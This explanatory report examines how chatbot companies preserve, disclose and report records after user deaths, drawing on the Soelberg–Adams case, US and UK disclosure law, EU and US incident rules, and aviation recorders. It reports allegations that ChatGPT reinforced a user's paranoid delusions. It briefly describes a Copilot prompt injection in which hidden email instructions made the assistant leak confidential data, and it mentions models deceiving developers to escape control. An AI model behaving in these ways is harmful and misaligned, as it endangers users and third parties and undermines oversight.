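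6. Review and release. The custodian should check the hold every six months, and whenever a police request expires or a case ends. Releasing it too early is the obvious danger, for instance when one relative settles while another can still sue. But a hold that nobody ends keeps a dead person's most private conversations on file indefinitely, along with what they wrote about family and friends. If nobody has sued and no investigation is open when the time limit for a lawsuit has passed, which can take longer when the heirs are children, the company should return the records to its normal schedule and delete whatever is overdue.

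## Handing records to coroners, courts and families

A company can preserve a dead user's chats for years without letting anyone read them. Whether it must hand them over depends mostly on who asks, because US law protects the text of messages much more strictly than other account data. The question is hardest when the user killed someone else, because the victim's family has no claim to the account.

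### The Soelberg and Adams case

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours over several months. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. The suit alleges that the chatbot reinforced Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and directed them at his mother (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, 2025).

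According to the complaint, Adams never used ChatGPT. Much of what the public knows about Soelberg's chats comes from several hours of videos he posted, in which he scrolled through them. Collins and colleagues found no specific discussion in the public chats of killing Adams or himself. The estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the full history. That history could help either side, because it might contain a threat that OpenAI missed, or advice to see a doctor, which the estate claims ChatGPT never gave.

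The full chat history might help to date the deaths. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) gives the date as August 3 and says police found the bodies two days later, while the Daily Journal gives August 5. The time of Soelberg's last message would narrow the range.

According to veda.ng, a personal website that draws on reporting by Ars Technica, OpenAI refused because Soelberg had accepted a confidentiality term. The site also reports a counterargument that OpenAI's own terms leave ownership of chats with the user, so Soelberg's passed to his estate. It does not clearly separate two lawsuits, so it is unclear which estate argued this. The difference matters because the killing alone would not have passed Soelberg's chats to the estate of his mother, Adams. In its public statement, OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking"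 and said it would review the filings, but it did not address the merits.

The confidentiality argument is awkward for OpenAI. In the Raine case, the company complained that the family had quoted the chats selectively. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company defended itself against a privacy suit by arguing that its terms "expressly inform users" that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". These positions don't strictly conflict with the confidentiality argument, since a company can warn users that a court might see their chats and still refuse to release them until a court asks. But a contract between OpenAI and Soelberg would be a weak reason to resist a judge who did ask.

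Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court on December 29, 2025. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause that suit as a duplicate of the Adams case, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that the risk of harm to others may differ from the risk of self-harm. The two estates may therefore need different parts of the same chat history, though the ruling did not decide who may read it. The Adams suit has since joined the coordinated cases in San Francisco, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

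The woman suing as Jane Doe over her former boyfriend's alleged stalking also had to begin without the full chat history. In a footnote to Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), her lawyers say they worked from the reports and emails he had sent her and from changes in his behavior. They cite a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of danger. The law professor Eugene Volokh read the exhibits and thought the title probably referred to the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy, though he admits he is guessing (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026)). The conversation itself would presumably show what the title meant.

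Adams's estate still lacked the full chat history when it sued, four months after her death. Doe's lawyers won an order for the logs within days, probably because she faced an immediate threat. But the man whose chats they sought was not a party to her case, and Volokh objects that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended without giving him a hearing. The same objection applies to releasing his chats. A dead user can't object either, so a judge in a case like Adams's could invite the user's estate to respond.

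### Who can ask for the chats

The table compares the main routes. The last column assumes that the user killed someone else and then died, as Soelberg did.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can obtain | If the user killed someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 5 notice sent to the company | A coroner in England or Wales | Any relevant record, if the company is within reach or cooperates | The victim's coroner can use it |
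| Schedule 5 notice sent to Ofcom | A coroner investigating a child's death | Data connected with the child's use of a regulated service | Doubtful if the child never used the chatbot |
| Medical examiner's subpoena | A US medical examiner or coroner whose state grants the power | Account details and login times | The same records |
| Search warrant | Police with probable cause to believe a crime occurred | Messages and other records | Available, but police may see little point without a trial |
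| Civil discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | Most other records; messages if an exception applies | The user's estate may have to consent |
| Executor's request | The user's own executor | Messages if the user consented or a court orders it | The victim's executor can't use it |
| Parent's request | The parents of a child who died | Whatever the company agrees to release | No use to the victim's parents |

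An English coroner can require records that are relevant to an investigation, regardless of who held the account, so a coroner investigating a death like Adams's could ask for the killer's chats. The inquest would matter more than usual because the killer, also dead, couldn't stand trial. However, the maximum fine for ignoring a coroner's notice is £1,000, which would be trivial for a large AI company.

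Ofcom has much stronger enforcement powers. In *Obtaining Information Regarding the Use of Online Services*, Durran, the Chief Coroner, lists other advantages of going through Ofcom. It can contact several companies at once and help word the request. It might suggest asking how a recommendation system works, for example, instead of demanding its code. A coroner could also ask a chatbot company how its memory feature shaped the replies. When an adult dies, Ofcom can still write a report for the coroner, but it can't use its child-death powers to make companies supply the data.

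In the United States, a medical examiner can subpoena records that help establish when someone was last active, but normally not the conversation itself. A judge can order a company to give officials more detailed records, but only for a criminal investigation, and a suspected suicide may not qualify.

Law enforcement can obtain the messages with a search warrant. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy is to release user content to law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy that also mentions subpoenas. OpenAI also requires a demand to identify the account unambiguously, which protects other users. A warrant for Soelberg's chats from the months before he died would mainly affect him, but a warrant for the chats of everyone who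 told ChatGPT that a relative was spying on them would expose many people who had done nothing wrong.

### Messages under the Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act, a US federal law from 1986, generally bars services that carry or store people's messages from disclosing the contents. Exceptions include warrants and the user's consent, but not civil subpoenas. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) concludes that the act probably stops private litigants from subpoenaing chats from a company like OpenAI, though it found no reported decision that directly addresses conversations with a chatbot.

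The doubt arises because the user is exchanging messages with the company's own software, rather than sending them through the company to another person. Pfefferkorn argues that this makes no difference, because people who visit a website are also communicating with a computer, and courts have treated those transmissions as electronic communications for more than 20 years. She would protect the chatbot's replies as well as the user's prompts. She also points out that a federal agent cited the act when applying for a warrant for ChatGPT data, but concedes that the agent may simply have copied standard wording.

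Two details of the act could weaken this protection. The intended recipient of a message can consent to its disclosure, so OpenAI may be able to consent if it counts as the recipient of a prompt. The act's rule for storage and processing services applies only if the company has no authority to use the contents for other purposes, but many chatbot companies can use chats to train new models. A court that accepted either argument could order disclosure under the ordinary rules of discovery.

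The Stored Communications Act applies even when the company holding the records is the defendant. In Viacom v. YouTube (2008), a federal judge refused to make YouTube hand over its users' private videos in a copyright suit against it. A chatbot company sued by a victim's family could cite that case to withhold chat records.

The act does let a company give private litigants records that aren't message contents. These would include the model version, the alert thresholds and the times of messages. It is less clear whether a company may share classifier scores, because the act defines contents to include information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning", and a high self-harm score reveals something about meaning.

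Litigants can often avoid the problem by asking the user for the chat records instead of the company. Colorado Lawyer cites Flagg v. City of Detroit (2008), in which a court made the city authorize the release of text messages that its pager company held. By the same reasoning, someone who can log in and export a chat history controls it and can't refuse to produce it just because it is stored on OpenAI's servers.

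Adams's estate may therefore have the best chance of obtaining the records if Soelberg's estate consents to their release. The act would then no longer bar disclosure, and the California Supreme Court held in Facebook v. Superior Court (2018) that a provider must obey a valid subpoena in such cases. But Adams's estate could hold her son's estate responsible for her death, so his executor might not want to help it gather evidence.

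### What an executor can obtain

Nearly every US state has a law on digital assets, most based on a model act from 2015. According to veda.ng, the act gives first priority to the user's choice in the company's own tool for naming a successor, then to the user's will, and then to the company's terms of service. Apple and Google offer such tools, but the site found none at OpenAI.

Under the model act, an executor can usually get a list of the dead person's communications, showing who sent each one and when. To get the contents, the executor needs the user's consent or a court order. Once a company has the right documents, it has 60 days to comply. If nobody has frozen the account, the company could delete a chat in that time.

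The model act takes its definition of contents from the Stored Communications Act. If chats count as communications under that federal act, the executor needs consent or a court order to read them. If they don't, they are probably ordinary digital files, which the executor can usually get without either. A company that argued in a lawsuit that the federal act didn't cover its chatbot could therefore have to give chats to executors much more often.

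Children rarely have a valid will, since most states set the minimum age at 18. Unless the child used the company's own tool to permit disclosure, the parents will probably need a court order. The family of John Ajemian, who died in 2006, had to go to court for his emails because he left no will either. In Ajemian v. Yahoo (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that his personal representatives could consent to disclosure on his behalf, so the federal Stored Communications Act allowed Yahoo to disclose the emails but did not require it to.

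### Coroners outside the United States

A British coroner seeking records from a US chatbot company can't use most of the Stored Communications Act's exceptions for officials, because they cover only American agencies. Since 2022, an agreement between the two countries has let British authorities send orders directly to US companies, but only in cases of serious crime, and an inquest is not a criminal investigation. In guidance for coroners, Durran says foreign law may limit what even Ofcom can obtain.

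US federal courts can also order a company to produce documents for a foreign proceeding, but this power doesn't override the act. In 2021, a federal judge ruled that the act prevented The Gambia from obtaining content that Facebook had removed, which the country wanted for its genocide case against Myanmar.

The most practical solution is for the coroner to ask the dead person's legal representative, often a parent if the person was a child, for written consent to release the chats. Under the reasoning in Ajemian, a US company could then disclose them without breaking the law. Providers could publish a consent form for foreign coroners and accept it without making the family go to court. They would still have to check that the coroner was genuine, since a stranger could fake the request.

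A company may be able to disclose some records without consent, because the act restricts other records less than it restricts message contents. In a case like Luca Walker's, it could supply the model version, the system prompt and the thresholds in force that night without revealing anything he wrote. It would need to be more careful with a classifier score or a notice about suicide, because either might reveal what the message was about.

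### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. Her inquest is the best-known British example of platform data helping to explain a death. Baroness Kidron told the House of Lords in 2024 that Molly had viewed, liked or shared 2,100 Instagram posts about depression, suicide or self-harm in the last six months of her life (Hansard).

The inquest heard that Molly saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts over those months. About 13% of them, or more than 11 a day, therefore concerned these subjects. The proportion alone doesn't show whether the posts made her depressed or whether she looked for them because she already was. The coroner, Andrew Walker, also considered how the posts reached her, and found that algorithms had selected some of the material without her asking.

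Walker concluded in September 2022 that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He found that the material had contributed more than minimally to her death. An executive from Meta, which owns Instagram, defended much of the material as safe but apologized for posts that broke the company's rules. A Pinterest executive accepted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it.

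Walker reached his conclusion nearly five years after Molly's death, and arguments over the companies' data took up part of that time. Evidence could be harder to recover in a chatbot case. Strangers wrote the posts she saw, and other people could see many of them. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, so if the company and the user's device both lose it, there is probably no other copy.

### Requests from bereaved parents

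British parents who don't want to wait for an inquest can ask a company directly for records. Parents who tried this told Ofcom they had faced "significant barriers" (*Supporting bereaved parents to get the answers they need from online services*, 2025). The duties that took effect on November 11, 2026, are meant to make the process clearer. They require companies to publish their disclosure policy, answer in a timely manner, and provide a support function and a complaints procedure.

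Ofcom published its final guidance the same day. It recommends, as good practice, that companies tell parents when someone else may take over their request, when support is available, and whether the company may redact what it sends them. Companies can still refuse every request, but a prompt refusal is better than months of silence because the parents can ask the coroner to act while the records still exist.

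The duties cover only services on Ofcom's Register of Categorised Services, which lists services that meet thresholds for size and features. A general search service can qualify if it has more than seven million UK users, which might bring in a large chatbot that searches the web. A small companion app would probably fall outside the register, even if it was the only service the child used. Providers outside the register could follow the same guidance voluntarily.

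### What a useful disclosure looks like

When a company hands over records, it should send a readable transcript, in order and in local time, for the coroner or jurors, and the original data behind it, so that an expert can check that the transcript left nothing out. At 40 messages a page, a year of messages from someone as active as Bowen Wan would fill 1,950 pages, so the transcript needs an index by date. Durran advises coroners to specify a period so that irrelevant material doesn't overwhelm them. If a company sends only part of the history for this reason, it should state which dates it left out.

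The original data will make little sense without a guide to its fields. The table shows invented entries that even a careful reader could misunderstand.

| Field and value | What a reader might think | What the guide should explain |
|---|---|---|
| time: 22:42Z | The user wrote at 10:42 p.m. | The time is in UTC, so it was 11:42 p.m. in a British summer |
| role: system | The user received this message | These are hidden instructions to the model |
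| self_harm: -1 | The classifier found very little risk | The classifier did not run |
| follows: 40 | Message 41 is missing | The user went back and edited message 41 |
| deleted_by: ttl | The user deleted the chat | A routine schedule deleted it |

The company should also include a signed statement of what is missing. The statement should distinguish between records that never existed, records the company deleted and records it is withholding, because "no further records located" could mean any of the three. Each calls for a different response. For example, an investigator can challenge a decision to withhold a record, but has to look elsewhere for one the company deleted.

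Along with the records, the developer should provide someone who can explain them. In US federal courts, a qualified person can certify that a computer system produces accurate records, so a witness often doesn't have to authenticate them. But a coroner may also need to know why a classifier failed to run, which the certificate doesn't cover. The executives at Molly Russell's inquest could discuss their companies' policies, but a chatbot case will often need an engineer who knows how the logging works. If a reviewer dismissed an alert, the company may also have to send someone from its safety team.

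### Privacy, trade secrets and the dead person's wishes

Chats linked to a death usually mention other people, and the company should remove the names of those who have no bearing on the case. It can replace each name with a consistent label, such as "Sister" or "Friend 2", so that readers can still follow the story and tell people apart, which would be hard if the names were blacked out. The judge or coroner should keep an unredacted copy in case a label hides something important.

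Names in a chat log can themselves be evidence. The Adams complaint alleges that ChatGPT cast Soelberg's mother, his friends and even delivery drivers as enemies. If OpenAI removed those names, investigators could not tell whom he might have threatened. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe's lawyers asked the court to make OpenAI notify other potential victims named in a different user's chats. As that request suggests, a company that finds a credible threat to a living person while redacting a log should also warn that person or the police.

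A protective order can limit who sees the rest. The order in the copyright litigation over ChatGPT's logs bars people with access from disclosing the data without permission or using it commercially, according to Bloomberg Law. The judge in a case like Adams's could let both sides' lawyers and experts read the full history but show relatives only the parts that matter to the lawsuit. This protects the user's privacy better than a public filing and is fairer than letting OpenAI choose which chats the other side sees.

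The same order can protect trade secrets. A company could put sensitive details of its classifiers in a separate file that only outside experts may open, so that a dispute over the file doesn't delay the transcript's release. Inquests are less predictable because they are usually public. A coroner decides what to disclose to the family and others with a formal role, and can redact it first. The company should therefore mark only its real secrets before sending anything, because the coroner can't tell which claims are serious if every page is marked.

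The dead person's wishes are harder to know. Austin Gordon left notes asking his family and friends to read his last long chat. Soelberg published some of his conversations, but he may not have wanted anyone to see the others. A teenager might have told a chatbot about being gay, or about violence by the parent who is now asking for the log. This is a good reason to give a child's chats to the coroner first when there is an inquest. The coroner can pass on what is relevant to the death and withhold the rest.

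Providers could spare families some of this guesswork with a setting that lets adults name someone to receive their chats after they die, or choose that no relative should. The provider should explain beside the setting that a court or coroner might still obtain the chats, because a user can't veto an investigation into someone else's death. Even if Soelberg had clearly asked for secrecy, a court should still have been able to learn what ChatGPT told him about his mother.

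## Reporting deaths to regulators and safety investigators

Court orders and preservation notices help only after someone has connected a death with a chatbot. If companies had to report such deaths, a regulator could learn of them sooner and compare many cases. In the EU, one user's suicide can be enough to oblige the developers of the most capable models to file a report. The main California and New York laws on chatbots and advanced AI don't require companies to report an individual suicide.

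### The EU rules

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to any of several harms, including "the death of a person" (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*), so a single death is enough.

The EU AI Act requires only some chatbot developers to report deaths. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems ten days to report a death, but a general chatbot usually isn't high-risk. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

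The code of practice for general-purpose models sets firmer deadlines. If a developer that has signed it finds or reasonably suspects a causal link between its model and a death, it should report the death within ten days of learning that the model was involved. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the report must cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

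A suicide could still go unreported in several ways. The code is voluntary, and it leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. Developers can comply with the Act by other means, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and would then have no fixed deadline for reporting. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model probably has no duty under Article 55, and the model's developer may never hear of the death. A developer may also conclude that its chatbot didn't contribute. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that reached the same view within ten days of a death could decide it had nothing to report.

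The Commission's reporting template wasn't designed for suicides. Sidhu and colleagues note that it has fields for an incident's start and end dates but doesn't define either. If a suicide follows months of conversation, the start could be the first mention of suicide or the chatbot's first unsafe reply. They also find that the template's questions about who was affected focus on users. Those questions would fit a case like Suzanne Adams's poorly, because she never used ChatGPT.

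### The California and New York rules

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. *California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of incident. One involves stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, and another involves a model that deceives its developer to escape control. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping to create a biological weapon or acting without meaningful supervision in a way that would be murder if a person did it. Encouraging suicide isn't on the list, and 51 separate suicides linked to one model probably wouldn't count as a single incident.

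The remaining kind is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". That phrase more naturally describes a system its developer can't direct or stop than a chatbot that ignores its safety instructions, though a family's lawyer could argue that such a chatbot is also out of control.

SB 53 also has a 24-hour deadline for alerting an authority, such as the police, to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline applies only if the danger comes from a critical safety incident, so a user who tells a chatbot about a suicide plan doesn't trigger it. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would have fallen below the threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured.

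New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same four kinds of incident as California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. That period can start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Both states ask for only four items: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports. In California they use a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A bereaved parent could use it, but the state doesn't have to review public reports.

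The laws on companion chatbots are closer to the subject, but they deal with prevention. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, limits operators' annual reports to their protocols and the number of crisis referral notices they issued, and forbids any information that identifies users. The total includes every notice, even when many go to the same user, and misses anyone who died without receiving one. An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have had operators report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. The final law left out those counts, which the state could have compared with the number of referrals.

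New York's companion law does not require companies to report incidents or keep records (reproduced in AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025). The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*), but it would need another way to find out that a company's crisis protocol had failed.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Contents | Record-keeping | Does one suicide count? |
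|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 10 days for a death | Dates, product version, likely cause | Logs for at least six months; technical documents for ten years | Only if the chatbot is high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | 10 days for a death under the code | Timeline, chain of events, model's role, root cause | At least five years under the code | Probably, if the developer suspects a causal link |
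| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for some imminent dangers | Four short items | No period for incident records | Almost certainly not |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours for some imminent dangers | The same four items | No period for incident records | Almost certainly not |
| California SB 243 | None; annual report from July 2027 | Yearly | Referral count and protocols | None | No |
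| New York companion law | None | None | None | None | No |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to retain information for five years, but only information they redact from documents they have to publish.

Other states may go further. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion bot laws, and nine of the laws take effect in 2027. The common themes it identifies include crisis protocols and safeguards for minors, but not reports of deaths.

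### Aircraft recorders

Regulators in other industries have had decades to decide what should be recorded routinely in case it is needed later. An airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least 25 hours of measurements, such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. Many US cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound and record over anything older.

A cockpit voice recorder that keeps only the last two hours of sound is usually adequate after a crash, because the recorder stops. It may not be adequate when the plane lands safely and the recorder keeps running. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed, but the recorder taped over the sound from the flight before anyone retrieved it. That May, Congress required airliners to have 25-hour voice recorders, with a deadline of 2030 for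 existing planes. Routine deletion of a dead user's chats causes the same problem by erasing evidence before investigators can retrieve it.

US law restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, can publish relevant parts of a transcript but not the audio. A judge can give the parties to a lawsuit more, but only after reviewing the material privately and deciding that a fair trial requires it. The aviation regulator doesn't use the recordings to penalize pilots. Lawyers can use the NTSB's factual findings in a suit for damages, but not its conclusions about the cause. These protections encourage pilots and airlines to cooperate, and families can still get the factual record.

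### Vehicle recorders and crash reports

A car's event data recorder keeps much less. Under existing US standards, any recorder fitted to a car must save speed and braking data for the five seconds before a crash, at two readings a second. In December 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, originally applying from September 2027. Research had found that five seconds of data often missed the start of a driver's attempt to avoid the crash. After an airbag deploys, the recorder locks the data so that a later event can't overwrite it.

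The data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions that include federal safety investigations. Unlike a cockpit recording, the data has no special protection from use in court, and lawyers often rely on it to show who was at fault.

Companies that make or operate automated vehicles must also report crashes to NHTSA. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, they must report a fatal crash within five days if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the system caused the crash. This avoids the main weakness of the EU rule for chatbots, which lets the company's view of what caused a death determine whether anyone else hears about it. But NHTSA lets companies withhold the software version and the written account of the crash from its public data as confidential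 business information, and those are two of the most useful fields for outside researchers.

### Medical device files

US manufacturers of medical devices have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death that their device may have caused or contributed to, and hospitals have ten working days. The manufacturer must keep a file on the event for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. The longer period makes sense because other patients may still be using the same design. The file must include the company's reasoning about whether to report, even if it decided not to. FDA inspectors can read and copy the files, and the public can search redacted reports.

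A report to the FDA isn't an admission that the device caused the death. Hospitals' reports also have strong protection from use in private lawsuits, but manufacturers' reports don't have the same protection.

| System | What it records | How long | Who may read it | Can it help assign blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Measurements from the aircraft | At least 25 hours | Accident investigators; often the parties to a lawsuit | Yes, though not through the NTSB's conclusions |
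| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech and sounds in the cockpit | 2 hours, moving to 25 | Accident investigators; litigants only with a judge's permission | Only within strict limits |
| Vehicle event data recorder | Speed, braking and other crash data | 5 seconds, moving to 20; locked after an airbag deploys | The owner; others with consent, a court order or another exception | Yes |
| Automated-driving crash report | Circumstances of the crash and the system involved | NHTSA keeps and publishes reports | NHTSA; the public, with redactions | Yes, though it doesn't establish fault |
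| Medical device event file | The event, the investigation and the decision whether to report | 2 years or the device's expected life, if longer | FDA inspectors; the public sees redacted reports | Sometimes; hospitals' reports have extra protection |

### What would work for chatbots

Fixed data fields would transfer most easily to chatbots. If every company recorded the model version, classifier score and conversation length in the same format, an investigator could compare deaths across companies without working out what each one meant by "flagged". Automatic capture would transfer too, since a chatbot service can record these fields for every reply without anyone having to decide that a conversation looks important.

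Automatic locking wouldn't work for chatbots. A car can detect a collision, but a chatbot service receives no signal when a user dies. The account becomes inactive, as it does when someone loses interest or switches to a competitor.

NHTSA's reporting trigger would also need changes. If an automated-driving system was on in the 30 seconds before a fatal crash, that is rarely a coincidence, but many people will have used a popular chatbot shortly before deaths unrelated to it. If a service with 900 million users had to report every user's suicide, it might have to file about 220 reports a day, based on the earlier estimate of 81,000 a year. It would also have to check its users against death records to find those deaths. A narrower rule could require a report when the company learns of a suspected suicide and the account had a serious self-harm flag in the previous 30 days. This rule would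 miss deaths where the classifier failed to flag the account, so a credible report from the family or a coroner should be enough even without a flag.

The limit on what a cockpit recorder holds is the hardest feature to copy. Pilots know that the microphone is on, and it records them at work for a matter of hours. Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for about seven months, roughly 200 times as long as a 25-hour recording, and much of what he wrote was private. A 25-hour window would have captured Luca Walker's last exchange with the chatbot but missed most of the months in which, according to the Raines, their son came to rely on ChatGPT. A regulator could reduce the intrusion by collecting the technical fields for the whole period but the text for only a few relevant days, leaving the full history to a coroner or court.

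### What an incident analyst needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to trace the causes of incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It divides causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and system prompt. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled its input, such as overlooking a warning or choosing a bad course of action. The researchers use this term without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

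Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply after a user claims to be writing a novel. Training that rewarded agreeable answers would be a system factor. A stored note that the user writes fiction would be a contextual factor. The model might have made an error of understanding by missing the danger, or an error of decision-making by detecting it and answering anyway. An investigator has to know which of these occurred because the remedies differ.

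It is hard to determine why an AI system failed from public information alone. For example, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could describe the attack, but not whether Copilot had failed to recognize the instructions as malicious or had recognized them and complied. To find out, they would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defenses.

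They recommend that companies store complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent makes purchases or financial decisions. Long conversations about suicide seem to be another such setting. Routine incident reports would contain only redacted logs, and investigators could ask for more.

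Agents also require records that a simple chatbot doesn't. If an agent tried to message a user's emergency contact but its login had expired, the conversation might show only that the agent promised to get help. Ezell and colleagues would have the developer keep records of the attempted action, the error and how the agent got access to the tool.

Automatic monitoring won't find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of faults. Those were technical faults, and a death at home is much harder for a company's software to detect. Public databases include some of the incidents that monitoring misses, but they rely heavily on news reports, so they probably overrepresent deaths that led to lawsuits. They also lack the logs an investigator would need to identify the cause.

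### An independent investigation board

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the NTSB, to investigate failures of automated systems. Such a board could examine several companies' records and publish recommendations without deciding who should pay damages. Ezell and colleagues also draw on aviation and recommend that governments build the expertise to analyze incident data and require companies to keep and share it. They warn that regulators with access to confidential records may lack the skills to interpret them, and that the public may learn little from investigations held in private.

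The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, published a highly critical report on Microsoft's handling of a 2023 intrusion. But it couldn't compel companies to provide evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025, the government dismissed its members while they were investigating the hacking of US telephone networks. An AI board would need a basis in law, the power to demand records, and members who don't work for the companies under investigation.

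The strongest objection comes from families, who could lose evidence if a company gave it to the board and then claimed it was confidential. To prevent this, lawmakers could follow the hospital rule described earlier, keeping the board's conclusions and staff interviews out of lawsuits but leaving the original records available to courts.

### One death, and a pattern across forty

Suppose a 24-year-old woman in Sacramento dies by suicide in February 2027, after exchanging 340 messages with a general-purpose chatbot. At message 210, the service showed her a crisis notice. She replied that she was working on a story, and the chatbot continued. The developer wouldn't have to report her death under SB 53. If SB 243 covers the chatbot, the company would count her crisis notice in the total number of notices it reports in 2028.

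A court hearing her family's lawsuit would have to decide whether the chatbot was a substantial factor in her death. The court would need her full conversation history, her medical history, and evidence from people who knew her.

An investigator looking for a pattern would start with other deaths. Suppose companies have reported 40 deaths, all involving one of two versions of the same model. Of these, 24 involved version B, the one the woman used. To compare the versions fairly, the investigator also needs to know how many high-risk conversations each version handled and how long those conversations were. In the table, a long conversation has more than 200 messages.

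| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 16 | 24 |
| High-risk conversations | 10 million | 30 million |
| Deaths per million conversations | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Short conversations: deaths and total | 1 in 2.5 million | 9 in 22.5 million |
| Short conversations: deaths per million | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Long conversations: deaths and total | 15 in 7.5 million | 15 in 7.5 million |
| Long conversations: deaths per million | 2.0 | 2.0 |

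Version B has more deaths, but version A's overall death rate is twice as high. When the investigator separates short conversations from long ones, the two versions have the same death rate within each group. Long conversations have five times the death rate of short ones, and version A's overall rate is higher only because a larger share of its conversations were long.

To do this, the investigator needs to know the model version, the conversation's length, the classifier scores, and what the service did in response, but not the woman's name or most of her messages. The company also has to supply totals for the millions of conversations that weren't followed by a death, which a court might never need to decide her case. Even without her name, an exact date of death and a town could identify her, so a shared database should give only a month and a region.

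The pattern doesn't prove that long conversations are themselves dangerous. People in greater distress may write more, and families may be more likely to notice and report a death that followed hundreds of messages. One death among version A's short conversations is also too few to give a reliable rate. Engineers could test whether length matters by sending a preserved model the same message after 20 earlier messages and after 300. If unsafe replies were much more common after 300, the company could change how it handles long conversations without waiting for a jury to decide what caused the woman's death.
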